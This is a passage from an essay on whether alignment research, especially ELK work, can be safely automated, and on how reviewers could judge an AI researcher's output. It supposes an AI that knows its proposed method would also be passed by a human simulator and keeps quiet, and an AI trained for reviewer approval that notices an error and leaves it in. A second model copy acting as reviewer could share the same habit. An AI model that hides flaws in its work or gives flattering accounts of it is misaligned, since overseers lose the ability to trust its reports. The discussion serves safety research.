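Humans also still choose the measures, and this choice is important. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise.

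### Judging the work of an AI researcher

Some alignment research can't be judged by a score. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to train honest reporters and presents convincing experiments. The AI may have worked out that a human simulator would pass the same experiments. If the reviewers haven't noticed this, they need the AI to tell them, so judging its research is itself a case of ELK.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related objection. Companies can measure progress in AI's abilities fairly objectively, for example by revenue, and can try again after a failure. Progress in alignment ultimately depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, and a serious failure might leave no second chance. The commenter concludes that AI research in general may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on the latter.

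Reviewers can miss important errors even when nobody is hiding them. The first version of the prover-estimator debate paper, released in 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and corrected it for the July 2026 revision. An AI trained to produce work that reviewers approve of might notice such an error and leave it in, even if it had no larger plan to deceive them. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work might not help, since the copy could have learned the same habit.

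*Can we safely automate alignment research* itself gives the best reply to these objections. Some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, particularly where experiments or formal methods can check it. Developers could automate that part first, do a huge amount of it, and use what they learn to automate the rest safely. Formal methods already help with proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lean, a program that checks proofs, with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of their proof.

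Much of the research on ELK fits this description. AI agents could build simulated factories to test reporters or try to recover planted secrets, and researchers could score the agents' work on ARC's current estimation problem by comparing it with random sampling. So even if the objection holds, automated researchers might speed up ELK research considerably.

The reply is weaker for the final step. A method that succeeds where researchers know the answer must also work where they don't, which is again the problem of easy-to-hard generalisation. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody has to decide whether its assumptions hold for a particular AI. For prover-estimator debate, that means deciding whether the AI can answer its own subclaims and whether people will judge the smallest ones correctly. Reviewers may be able to make a few such decisions well if automated research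 has given them better tools and the AI is no better at these decisions than they are. If the AI is much better, they will have to trust its judgement on some of them.
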